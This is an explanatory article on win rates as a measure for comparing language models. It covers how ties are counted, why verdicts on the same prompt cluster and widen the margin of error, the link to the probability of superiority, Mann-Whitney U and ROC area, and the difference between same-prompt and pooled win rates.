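# Win rate as a probability of superiority, and how to compute its uncertainty

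## What a win rate is and what its margin of error means

A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one language model's answer to another's, with a tie counting as half a win. Researchers often use it to compare alignment methods, which train a model to behave more as people want. In a typical study, researchers train one model with a new method, A, and another with an older method, B, give both the same prompts, and report A's win rate against B. A second team repeating the study with fresh prompts would get a somewhat different percentage. The margin of error, the "plus or minus" after the percentage, describes how far chance alone is likely to have moved it.

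*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a fixed set of 805 instructions typical of what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The model under test and a baseline model each answer every instruction. A third language model, the judge, reads the two answers in random order and returns the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities. Swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%, and a model compared with itself scores 50%, so 50% indicates no difference. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses the same instructions to compare each newly aligned model with the unaligned model it started from.

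The judge may also be a person. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts from the relevant occupation to rank unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Cost explains much of the move to model judges. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a complete run of its automatic benchmark, Arena-Hard, costs $20. A verdict can also combine several judgments. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had the model GPT-4.1 judge each pair of Arena-Hard answers twice, the second time in reverse order, converted its five possible labels into numbers from −2 to 2, and averaged the two scores. A positive average was a win for the candidate model and zero was a tie. Both human and model judges make errors, which add further uncertainty.

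Papers count ties differently, which can change the win rate a lot. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of human annotators preferred the newly trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the old one in 8.7%, leaving about 40.6% ties. The new model's win rate is 50.7% if only wins count, but 71% if each tie counts as half a win. For the majority vote of the model judges, the corresponding figures are 63.3% and 75%, so the gap between human and model judges shrinks from about 13 points to 4 when each tie counts as half a win. *GOPO* (2026) counts only the prompts its training algorithm wins outright, while GDPval's figure of 47.6% for the best model it tested counts each tie as a full win. Counting each tie as half a win has the advantage that two identical models always score 50%.

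### No answer key

A multiple-choice exam can be scored with an answer key instead of a judge, but a request for a short story, or for help with an awkward letter, has many good answers and no key. Dubois and colleagues add that scoring against reference answers is difficult because it is hard to collect references that cover every valid response. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that requests of this kind make up 56.4% of real use of language models.

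Comparison helps here because picking the better of two stories seems easier than writing one. Motwani and colleagues tested this with two small models. Each wrote several stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs and kept the one that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the chosen story with five others for the same prompt. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when the small model had only two to pick from, and they won more often as the number of candidates grew. The experiment uses GPT-5.2's judgments as its measure of quality, so strictly it shows that small models can recognise which stories a larger model will prefer.

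There is also a theoretical argument for win rates. Much alignment training uses preference data, which consist of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask which ways of scoring a model follow from such data without extra assumptions. They require, first, that for a single prompt and one fixed answer on each side, the score rises with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Second, every prompt and every answer must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only win rates meet both conditions, counting as win rates those variants that apply an increasing function to the preference probability before averaging. The proof does not show that the judge's preferences deserve to be satisfied.

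*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of training on human feedback by their win rates over a common baseline. The comparison uses 1,000 prompts held out of training, with a simulated human as the judge. From these win rates, the paper concludes that its best method needs fewer than 20,000 human choices to match what the standard method achieves with 200,000.

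### Several answers per prompt

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a strong answer one time and a weak one the next. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* removes this randomness by making each model always choose its most probable next word. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this merely to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and may replace variation between answers to the same question with variation between questions. For example, a model with a 60% chance of getting one true-or-false question right and a 40% chance on another would always get the first right and the second wrong, so its scores would differ more between the questions than its chances did. Sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores reduces the noise without changing the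 model's behaviour.

Some notation makes this design easier to discuss. Let N be the number of prompts. On each prompt, A's model writes m answers and B's model writes n, and the judge compares every answer of A with every answer of B. The verdict on a pair of answers, h(a, b), is 1 if A's answer wins, 0 if it loses and 1/2 for a tie. Prompt i thus yields m × n verdicts, and their average is the prompt-level win rate:

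W_i = (sum of the verdicts on prompt i) / (m × n)

The study's win rate is the average of W_1 through W_N. If both models kept answering prompt i forever, W_i would converge to a fixed value, θ_i, the true win rate on that prompt.

Here is an invented set of verdicts for one prompt, with four answers from each model:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
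| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The verdicts add up to 9.5, so W_i is 9.5/16, or about 0.59. B's answer b₃ is poor and loses to all four of A's answers. If B's model had happened to write a better answer, as many as four verdicts would have changed at once.

Published studies use different versions of this design. On FictionBench, the story-writing test that Motwani and colleagues use, each model writes two answers to each of 20 prompts. GPT-5.2 judges 40 pairs seven times each, giving 280 comparisons from 80 answers. In GDPval, each model attempts each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts compare each attempt with a human professional's work. This gives nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model, from 660 attempts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples eight answers from every model to each of 200 prompts, but scores them singly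 instead of in pairs.

Comparing every pair of answers makes the number of verdicts grow much faster than the number of answers or prompts. With 500 prompts and four answers from each of two models, each prompt gives 4 × 4 = 16 verdicts, so the study has 8,000 verdicts from 4,000 answers. With eight answers per model, it would have 32,000 verdicts from 8,000 answers, but still only 500 prompts.

### Sampling, spread and dependence

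In statistics, the population is everything a claim is about, and the sample is the part of it that has been examined. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen, infinitely large population of possible questions. This is an idealisation, but results on 500 prompts can't support a claim about other prompts without some such assumption. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider universe because it must also account for chance in which questions went into the benchmark. A difference between two models can therefore be clear on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider universe. A claim that one alignment method beats another is usually about the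 wider universe.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance of values from their mean. A verdict that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in an even contest and zero when one side always wins. The standard error measures how far a sample's average typically lies from the population's. For K independent values with variance V, it is √(V/K), so halving it takes four times as much data. The usual large-sample 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. Over many repeated studies, about 95% of intervals built this way should contain the population value.

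The word "independent" carries much of the weight there. Two values are independent if knowing one gives no help in guessing the other. Covariance measures how far two values move together: multiply the distance of one from its average by the distance of the other from its own, and average the products. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and low together. The scores of two models across a set of prompts behave like this when, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* notes, both models find the same prompts hard. Covariance matters for standard errors because it enters the variance of any sum:

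Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

An average of values with positive covariance is therefore less certain than an average of the same number of independent ones. If two verdicts always agree, the second adds no information.

A cluster is a group of observations that share a source and so may be correlated. The effect of clustering on the margin of error varies by dataset. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges react to the wording of their instructions, has 250 relevance items drawn from only 50 search topics. When the researchers recomputed their intervals by topic or other source record instead of by item, none widened by more than 0.002. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

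### 52% of 8,000 verdicts

Suppose that in the study with 500 prompts and four answers per model, A wins 52% of the 8,000 verdicts and there are no ties. The usual binomial formula, which puts p(1 − p) for the variance and the number of verdicts for K, gives

standard error = √(0.52 × 0.48 / 8,000) ≈ 0.0056

Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error of plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. The interval runs from 50.9% to 53.1% and excludes 50%, so A's lead looks too large to be luck. Most benchmark papers don't report an interval like this. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

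But the formula assumes that the 8,000 verdicts are independent, and they are not. Each answer takes part in four verdicts, as b₃ did in the grid above. Verdicts on the same prompt are also related when they have no answer in common. If method A has made its model good at verse and the prompt asks for a sonnet, a win for a₁ over b₁ makes a win for a₂ over b₂ more likely. The 16 verdicts on each prompt therefore form a cluster. Miller warns against the same mistake in ordinary question-and-answer tests, where pooling all the repeated answers into one standard error violates the assumption of independent draws.

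Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, shows how badly such a calculation can go wrong when leaderboard entries are compared and each entry appears in many pairs. In a simple model with a known true value, 40 entries make 780 pairs, and nominal 95% intervals that treated the pairs as independent contained the true value only 31% of the time. With 160 entries and 12,720 pairs, this fell to 16%, because the extra pairs narrowed the interval much faster than they added information. When Huang used truly independent pairs and changed nothing else, the formula worked correctly. These exact percentages do not carry over to win rates, where comparisons are grouped by prompt, but win rates involve the same kind of reuse.

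One remedy is to compute the interval from the clusters. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) collected 600 human votes for each model on each dataset, about six for each of 100 people whose writing the model had to imitate. It computed a win rate for each of those 100 people, then calculated the standard error from the 100 win rates instead of the 600 votes. This interval doesn't account for the fact that each annotator also cast ten votes. Using the same method for the 500-prompt study requires the spread of its 500 prompt-level win rates, which can't be calculated from the 52% and the count of 8,000.

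## The probability of superiority as a measure of effect size

Researchers in psychology and medicine have long used the calculation behind a prompt-level win rate. They compare every member of one group with every member of another to estimate the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random draw from the first group beats a random draw from the second, plus half the chance of a tie. On a single prompt, the two groups are the m answers from A's model and the n answers from B's, and the probability of superiority is θ_i, the true win rate on that prompt.

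### From a test statistic to an effect size

In the 1940s Wilcoxon, and then Mann and Whitney, devised a test of whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. Its statistic, U, is the number of pairs, with one value from each group, in which the first group's value is larger, with each tie counting as half. U can also be computed without comparing every pair, by ranking all the values together from the lowest, with tied values sharing the average of their ranks. U is then the sum of the first group's ranks minus m(m + 1)/2, where m is the number of values in the first group and m(m + 1)/2 is the smallest total their ranks can have.

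The verdicts in the invented 4 × 4 grid above fit a single order, from worst to best: b₃, a₃, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₄, then a₁ and b₄ tied. A's answers have ranks 2, 4, 6 and 7.5, which add up to 19.5. Subtracting 4 × 5/2 = 10 leaves U = 9.5, which is also the sum of the verdicts, and dividing by the 16 pairs gives 0.59 again. A judge who compares answers directly can also give circular verdicts: a₁ beats b₁, b₁ beats a₂, a₂ beats b₂, and b₂ beats a₁. No order fits those verdicts, but their average still estimates A's chance of winning.

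Researchers usually convert U into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the groups did not differ. A p-value depends heavily on the sample size. In *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, Fiel Peres gives the example of sedentary and active people whose average fasting glucose differs by 0.3 mmol/L. With 10 people per group the p-value is 0.278, and with 50 it is 0.014, although the averages and the spread are identical. An effect size instead measures how large the difference is, whatever the sample size. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives an effect size.

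In 1971, Wolfe and Hogg proposed using this probability to report data. McGraw and Wong introduced it to psychologists in 1992 as the "common language effect size", or CL, because readers with no knowledge of statistics can understand it. The name "probability of superiority" comes from Grissom, who in *Probability of the Superior Outcome of One Treatment Over Another* (1994) urged psychologists to report it. Vargha and Delaney (2000), in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, proposed a version called A, which works for any variable whose values can be ordered. Metsämuuronen (2025), in *Five New Nonparametric Estimators of Common Language Effect Size*, shows that for two groups Grissom's measure and A are algebraically identical.

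*Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator* (Ruscio and Gera, 2013) summarises Vargha and Delaney's criticisms of CL. McGraw and Wong calculated CL by assuming that scores are normally distributed, which A does not require. Their adaptation of CL to discrete scores, such as ratings from 1 to 7, had conceptual weaknesses, whereas A needs no adaptation because it gives half credit for ties. McGraw and Wong also extended CL to several groups and to repeated measurements of the same people. These extensions were not true generalisations because with two groups they did not reduce to the original measure, and a value of 0.50 did not always mean that the groups were evenly matched.

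Ruscio and Gera illustrate A with two groups, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. Of the nine pairs, the first group wins six, ties two and loses one, so A is 7/9, or 0.78. The share of outright wins is only 0.67. The treatment of ties matters even more for language models, because model judges often give coarse scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scored answers one at a time, and about 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. With that many ties, a model compared with itself would win outright only about 17% of the time.

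### The formula for normal scores

When scores do follow normal distributions, the probability of superiority depends only on their means and standard deviations (a standard deviation is the square root of a variance). Let A's scores have mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, and B's have μ_B and σ_B. Draw one score from each independently and subtract B's from A's. The difference of two independent normal values is also normal. Its mean is μ_A − μ_B, and its variance is σ_A² + σ_B², because independent variances add even when the values are subtracted. A wins when the difference is above zero, which has probability

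P(A wins) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. Exact ties have probability zero.

Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, works through McGraw and Wong's best-known example, the heights of young American adults. Men average 69.7 inches with a standard deviation of 2.8, and women 64.3 inches with a standard deviation of 2.6. The difference in means is 5.4 inches, which divided by √(2.8² + 2.6²), or about 3.82, gives 1.41. Φ(1.41) is 0.92, so a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92% of the time.

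The formula can be close even when scores are far from normal. Ruscio and Gera reanalysed a survey in which 516 people rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to accept a stranger's offer of casual sex. The women's scores were far from normal, since 82% of them answered 1. Comparing every man's rating with every woman's, and counting ties as half, gives a 0.82 probability that the man's is higher. The normal formula, applied to the survey's means and standard deviations, gives 0.84.

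Psychologists more often report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the groups' common standard deviation. If both groups have standard deviation σ, the denominator in the formula is σ√2, and the probability of superiority becomes Φ(d/√2). The table converts the values of d that Cohen labelled small, medium and large, along with the height example. Its last two columns give the same probability on other scales.

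| | Cohen's d | Probability of superiority, A | Cliff's delta, 2A − 1 | Win odds, A/(1 − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.11 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.28 | 1.76 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.43 | 2.50 |
| Heights | 2.0 | 0.921 | 0.84 | 11.7 |

The table can also be read from win rate to d. If scores were normal with equal spread, a 52% win rate would correspond to a d of about 0.07, well below what Cohen called small. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 53 win-rate comparisons from published papers and found a median claimed improvement of 7 percentage points. An increase of that size from 50% would correspond to a d of about 0.25. Fiel Peres warns that labels like "small" are rules of thumb and need not match practical importance. A d of 0.8 counts as large, but it may correspond to a difference of only 0.2 mmol/L in fasting glucose, which in many contexts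 has no clinical significance.

Cliff's delta is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which equals 2A − 1. If w, l and t are the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie, then A is w + t/2 and 1 − A is l + t/2. Subtracting 1 − A from A gives 2A − 1, and the ties cancel to leave w − l. Delta ranges from −1, when every comparison is a loss, to 1, when every comparison is a win, and is 0 when wins and losses are equally likely.

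Win odds divide A by 1 − A instead. Win odds count each tie as half a win for each side, so they can be much lower than the ratio of wins to losses. About two-fifths of the human verdicts in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* were ties. For these verdicts, Cliff's delta is 0.42 and the win odds are about 2.4, but the new model had 5.8 wins for every loss. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the ratio of wins to losses could easily overestimate the new model's lead.

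### The area under an ROC curve

Radiologists arrived at the same number from a different problem. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, use brain scans of 109 patients, 51 with disease and 58 without. One reader rated every scan from 1, definitely normal, to 5, definitely abnormal. To turn the ratings into diagnoses, a hospital must choose a cut-off. A strict cut-off misses some disease, while a lenient one raises more false alarms:

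| Call a scan abnormal if rated | Diseased patients caught | Healthy patients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 of 51 (65%) | 2 of 58 (3%) |
| 4 or more | 44 of 51 (86%) | 13 of 58 (22%) |
| 3 or more | 46 of 51 (90%) | 19 of 58 (33%) |
| 2 or more | 48 of 51 (94%) | 25 of 58 (43%) |
| 1 or more | 51 of 51 (100%) | 58 of 58 (100%) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs of percentages, with the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged on the horizontal axis and the share of diseased patients caught on the vertical axis. Straight lines join the points, starting at the origin. If the ratings were unrelated to disease, the two shares would rise equally, so the curve would follow the diagonal and the area under it would be 0.5. If the ratings were perfect, every diseased patient would be caught before any healthy patient was flagged, and the area would be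 1.

The area under the curve is a probability of superiority. We can divide the horizontal axis into 58 strips of equal width, one for each healthy patient. If no diseased patient has the same rating as that healthy patient, the height of the curve above the strip is the share of the 51 diseased patients who have a higher rating and so win the comparison. Where healthy and diseased patients share a rating, the curve slopes upwards across their strips, and its average height there is the share of diseased patients with higher ratings plus half the share with the same rating. The area is therefore the average, over the healthy patients, of the share of comparisons that the diseased patients win, counting ties as half.

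The scans confirm this. Eleven healthy patients have a rating of 4. Each loses to the 33 diseased patients rated 5 and ties with the 11 rated 4. That gives 38.5 points per healthy patient, or 423.5 for all eleven. Adding the other four ratings in the same way gives 2,642 points from 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs, or 0.893. Hanley and McNeil get the same figure by measuring the area under the curve when its points are joined by straight lines. They assume nothing about the shape of either group's scores. Fitting a smooth curve based on normal distributions gives a slightly higher area, 0.911, because five ratings are too coarse to separate every pair. They also note that the 2,958 comparisons are not independent, which matters for the variance.

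For language models, A's answers take the place of the diseased patients, B's answers take the place of the healthy ones, and the judge's scores are the ratings. The area under the ROC curve is then A's win rate on the prompt. It also measures how well the judge's scores can be used to tell the two models' answers apart. At a win rate of 52%, someone guessing which model wrote an answer from its score alone would do barely better than chance.

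Hanley and McNeil also connect the area to a different experiment, in which the reader sees one normal and one abnormal scan side by side and picks the abnormal one. Under the theory they use, the chance of picking correctly equals the area from separate ratings. Model judges' separate ratings and direct choices don't always agree this well. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judge models scored pairs of answers separately on a 10-point scale. The average gaps between the two sets of answers were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither was statistically significant. The judges still picked winners when asked to choose between the same answers directly, but on questions with almost no gap in scores they often changed their choice when asked again.

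Forced choices can also reflect real differences between answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports that direct comparison reduced ties from 66.5% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the study's reference standard ranked one answer higher, the judge almost always chose a side and was right 78.5% of the time. The separate scores were too coarse to show these differences. A win rate from direct comparisons can therefore differ from one based on separate scores, even with the same judge and answers.

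### Strengths of an order-only measure

The probability of superiority depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. This suits judge scores, since nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 on a judge's scale means as much as the step from 8 to 9. An extremely high score also has no more influence than one just above all the scores it is compared with. Ruscio and Gera add that the measure doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the groups. In the height example, if nearly everyone in the sample were of one sex, the correlation between sex and height would fall from 0.71 towards zero, but the probability that the man is taller would stay at 92%.

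The other main argument for the probability of superiority is that it is easier to understand. *Probabilistic index* (2006) recommends a probability as easier for doctors to use than a difference in standard deviations, and illustrates the difficulty with the question "How much improvement is a half SD?" Wuensch reserves judgement because people without training "have some funny ideas about probabilities". A win rate of 60%, for example, is easy to misread as meaning that the winner's answers are 60% better.

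Although the probability of superiority doesn't depend on the scale of measurement, Senn (2011) objects in *U is for Unease* that measures of this family still depend strongly on how the results are distributed in each clinical trial. For example, suppose A's answers average one point more than B's. Under the normal formula, A wins 76% of comparisons if both models' scores have a standard deviation of 1, but only 57% if it is 4. Two studies could therefore find the same average improvement and report very different win rates because one sampled more varied answers.

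### How much better the winner is

Best-of-k sampling shows most clearly what a win rate leaves out. A model writes k answers to a prompt, a scoring function rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Suppose that a judge who ranks answers by that same score compares it with one fresh answer from the same model. If no two scores tie, the result follows from counting alone. There are k + 1 answers in all, each drawn in the same way, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh answer wins only if it is the highest, which has probability 1/(k + 1). The best of k therefore wins with probability

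k/(k + 1)

This is 67% for two answers, 80% for four and 90% for nine. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that k/(k + 1) is an upper limit, and ties bring the win rate below it. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. The best of four then wins 72% of the time instead of 80%, counting a tie as half a win, and the win rate cannot exceed 75% however many answers are drawn.

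The counting argument does not depend on the size of the scores. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a single answer averages 50 and the best of four averages 80. If they are spread evenly between 49.9 and 50.1, the averages are 50 and 50.06. The win rate is 80% in both cases, although the gain is 30 points in one and 0.06 in the other. Cohen's d is also the same in both cases, because it divides the gain by the spread, and both shrink by the same factor. Only the gain in the original units distinguishes the two cases, and it is useful only if those units are meaningful.

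A large gain in score may not be a gain in quality. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-k sampling on 1,319 school mathematics problems, with 512 stored answers to each from three models. As the number of candidates grew, the average score of the selected answer kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. A judge who ranked answers by the selection score would still have reported a rising win rate. Judges usually have their own ranking, as GPT-5.2 did when Motwani and colleagues had it compare stories that smaller models had selected. In that case, k alone doesn't determine the win rate, though the win rate still can't exceed k/(k + 1) if the judge's ranking is consistent.

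The loss of magnitude becomes more serious when a win rate combines different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two models compared on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one, a benefit they value at 100. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is far more useful overall. They prove that no training method that uses only the outcomes of comparisons can always find the model its developer would prefer, because the same outcomes are compatible with different preferences between models. Win rates used for evaluation are affected too, because they are computed from the same kind of data.

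The Bradley–Terry model, common in alignment training, estimates how much better one answer is than another from how often it wins. It assumes that the probability of winning is a fixed function of the gap in quality between the two. Whitfill and Slocum object that fixing an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice might each produce an answer that beats the original nearly 100% of the time. The model would then treat the two improvements as equally important.

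Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected such amounts for over 25,000 pairs, and annotators reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. The value was 6.34 for a pair in which one answer listed common data structures, as the prompt asked, and the other was just an error code. It was 0.13 for a pair in which both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly and one was more formal and informative. A win rate would count each as one win. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on wins. This is good evidence that the amounts contain consistent information that wins lack, but weaker evidence that they measure importance correctly, since nobody actually had to pay.

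Defenders of win rates reply that preference data often record only which of two answers was preferred, so any claim about the size of the difference requires an added assumption. Zhang and Ranganath, who start from such data in arguing for win rates, point out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes a lot. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model requires A to beat C about 78% of the time, but real preferences need not follow this pattern. There is also a practical reason to ask only which answer is better. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that judges differed considerably when scoring answers from 0 to 5 but barely disagreed about which of two answers was better, although direct comparison introduced a new error from the order in which the judge saw them.

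This reply holds for data that record only a winner, but some studies record how much better the winner was and then discard that information. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), raters could mark one system's answer as "somewhat better" or "much better" than another's. The win rate counts both as a win, and so does the "win difference" that the study calculates from it. This win difference is the same measure as Cliff's delta. Reporting the share of wins in each category would have kept the distinction without assuming how much larger "much" is than "somewhat".

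## Same-prompt and pooled win rates answer different questions

With more than one prompt, there are two ways to compare A's answers with B's. One is to compare answers to the same prompt and then average over the prompts. The other is to pool the scores from all prompts and compare every one of A's scores with every one of B's. The two methods can give different winners.

Suppose models A and B each answer three prompts once, and a judge scores the answers. A scores 2, 4 and 0 on the three prompts, while B scores 1, 3 and 5. The table shows the result of each of A's answers against each of B's, with 1 for a win by A and 0 for a loss.

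| | B on prompt 1 (scored 1) | B on prompt 2 (scored 3) | B on prompt 3 (scored 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on prompt 1 (scored 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A on prompt 2 (scored 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A on prompt 3 (scored 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same-prompt comparisons lie on the diagonal, and A wins two of those three. Over the whole table, A wins only three of nine.

### The two targets in symbols

Let θ_ij be the chance that A's answer to prompt i outscores B's answer to prompt j, plus half the chance of a tie. When i and j are the same prompt, this is θ_i, the true win rate on that prompt. For N prompts, the two targets are

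same-prompt win rate: θ = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_N) / N

pooled win rate: θ_pool = (sum of θ_ij over every i and j) / N²

The pooled win rate consists almost entirely of comparisons between answers to different prompts. In the study with 500 prompts and four answers per model to each prompt, pooling would compare each of one model's 2,000 scores with each of the other's 2,000. Of those 4 million comparisons, only 8,000, or 0.2%, are between answers to the same prompt.

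Pooling needs a separate score for each answer, because a judge who only picks the better of two answers to the same prompt gives no verdict on A's sonnet against B's tax advice. The scores must also mean the same thing on every prompt. Take the earlier example in which A's answers average one point more than B's, both models' scores have a standard deviation of 1, and A wins 76% of comparisons. Suppose this holds on every prompt, but prompts vary in difficulty, which shifts both models' averages by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 3 across prompts. The same-prompt win rate is still 76%, but the pooled win rate is 59%.

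A textbook Mann–Whitney test on the pooled scores concerns θ_pool, which measures whether A's answer to any prompt tends to outscore B's answer to any prompt. In the three-prompt example, U is 3, below the 4.5 expected of evenly matched groups, although A wins most of the same-prompt comparisons. If the three prompts stood for three equally common kinds of prompt, more data would only make it more certain that the same-prompt win rate is 67% and the pooled win rate is 33%. The test also assumes that all the scores are independent, as *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Effects for Clustered Data* (Liu and Harrar, 2022) points out, but two models' scores on the same prompts usually are not. Researchers can still use U to get the same-prompt win rate by calculating it separately on each prompt, dividing by the number of pairs to get W_i, and averaging the results.

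### Pooling in a robot experiment

*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled probability of superiority. Its method, SCOUT, lets a robot revise its guess about an object's hidden physical properties after each failed attempt. A robot arm had to pick up or push a long box whose centre of mass was on the left, in the middle or on the right. SCOUT and a non-adaptive version each made ten runs per position, and the researchers counted the attempts each run needed, up to a limit of ten. They then pooled the positions and compared each of the 30 SCOUT runs with each of the 30 non-adaptive runs. With ties counted as half, SCOUT needed fewer attempts in 65% of the 900 pairs when picking up the box and 72% when pushing it.

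Only 300 of the 900 pairs compare runs at the same position. The researchers pooled because they had just ten runs per method at each position. They argue that pooling is fair because every position contributes ten runs to each method, "so position cannot favor either side." This balance means that two methods with identical chances at each position would come out at 50%, but it does not make the pooled win rate match the same-position win rate. The two rates differ in the three-prompt example, which is balanced in the same way.

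A model can even be ahead on every prompt and behind in the pooled comparison. Suppose B always scores 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second. A has a 60% chance of scoring 2 on the first prompt and a 60% chance of scoring 4 on the second, and otherwise scores 0. A wins 60% of the time on each prompt. But pooling also compares scores from different prompts, and A's 2 never beats B's 3, so A's pooled win rate is only 45%.

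A reversal like this is unlikely in the robot experiment. When picking up the box, SCOUT averaged 2.0, 2.7 and 1.8 attempts at the three positions, compared with 3.2, 3.6 and 3.0 for the version that does not adapt. SCOUT also did better at every position when pushing. Each method's average for picking up varies by less than one attempt across positions, so the same-position win rate for that task is probably close to 65%.

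### Hand's paradox

Medical statisticians call this kind of disagreement Hand's paradox, after David Hand, who described it in 1992. A clinical trial usually gives each patient either the new treatment or the control, so it can estimate the chance that a treated patient does better than a different, untreated patient. A patient deciding whether to take the treatment would rather know the chance that it will help them, which depends on how the same person would do with and without it.

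Greenland, Fay and colleagues (2020), in *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*, write X_i for patient i's outcome under the control and Y_i for the same patient's outcome under the treatment, with higher values being worse. A trial estimates P(Y_i > X_j), where i and j are different patients, whereas the share of patients harmed is P(Y_i > X_i). The paper responds to a widely downloaded article that had confused the two. In that article's example, people on a weight-loss drug ended up one pound lighter on average than people on a placebo, and a probability of 0.486 was presented as the proportion who got worse. If the drug took exactly one pound off everybody, nobody got worse, and the probability is close to one half only because people's weights differ by much more than a pound.

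In their simplest example, lower outcomes are better. Outcomes under the control are 2, 4 or 6, each equally common, and outcomes under the treatment are 1, 3 or 5, also equally common. A treated patient does worse than a different, untreated patient a third of the time. If a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are unrelated, the treatment also harms a third of patients. If the treatment turns 2 into 1, 4 into 3 and 6 into 5, it harms nobody. If it turns 2 into 3, 4 into 5 and 6 into 1, it harms two-thirds. The trial would produce the same data in all three cases.

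The paradox can occur with ordinary effect sizes. Greenland and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Fay and colleagues that, for normal outcomes with equal spread, the two probabilities can fall on opposite sides of one half whenever the trial's figure is between 0.17 and 0.83. This range includes all the effects that Cohen labelled small, medium or large.

One argument for the pooled win rate is that it has a causal meaning. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) credits Fay and colleagues with showing that it corresponds to the average change in a person's percentile when they go from control to treatment. In the three-prompt example, B's scores of 1, 3 and 5 are at the 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles of B's own scores, counting a tie as half. A's scores of 2, 4 and 0 would be at the 33rd, 67th and 0th. Replacing B's answer with A's therefore gains 17 percentile points on each of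 the first two prompts and loses 83 on the third. The average is a loss of 17 points, which is the gap between the pooled win rate of 33% and an even 50%.

The pooled win rate thus partly reflects how badly A did on the third prompt, whereas the same-prompt win rate counts it as one loss. This is an advantage if scores are comparable across prompts, which is often doubtful. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* prefers the comparison within a person. It notes that the two measures are guaranteed to agree only under strong assumptions, such as that the treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount.

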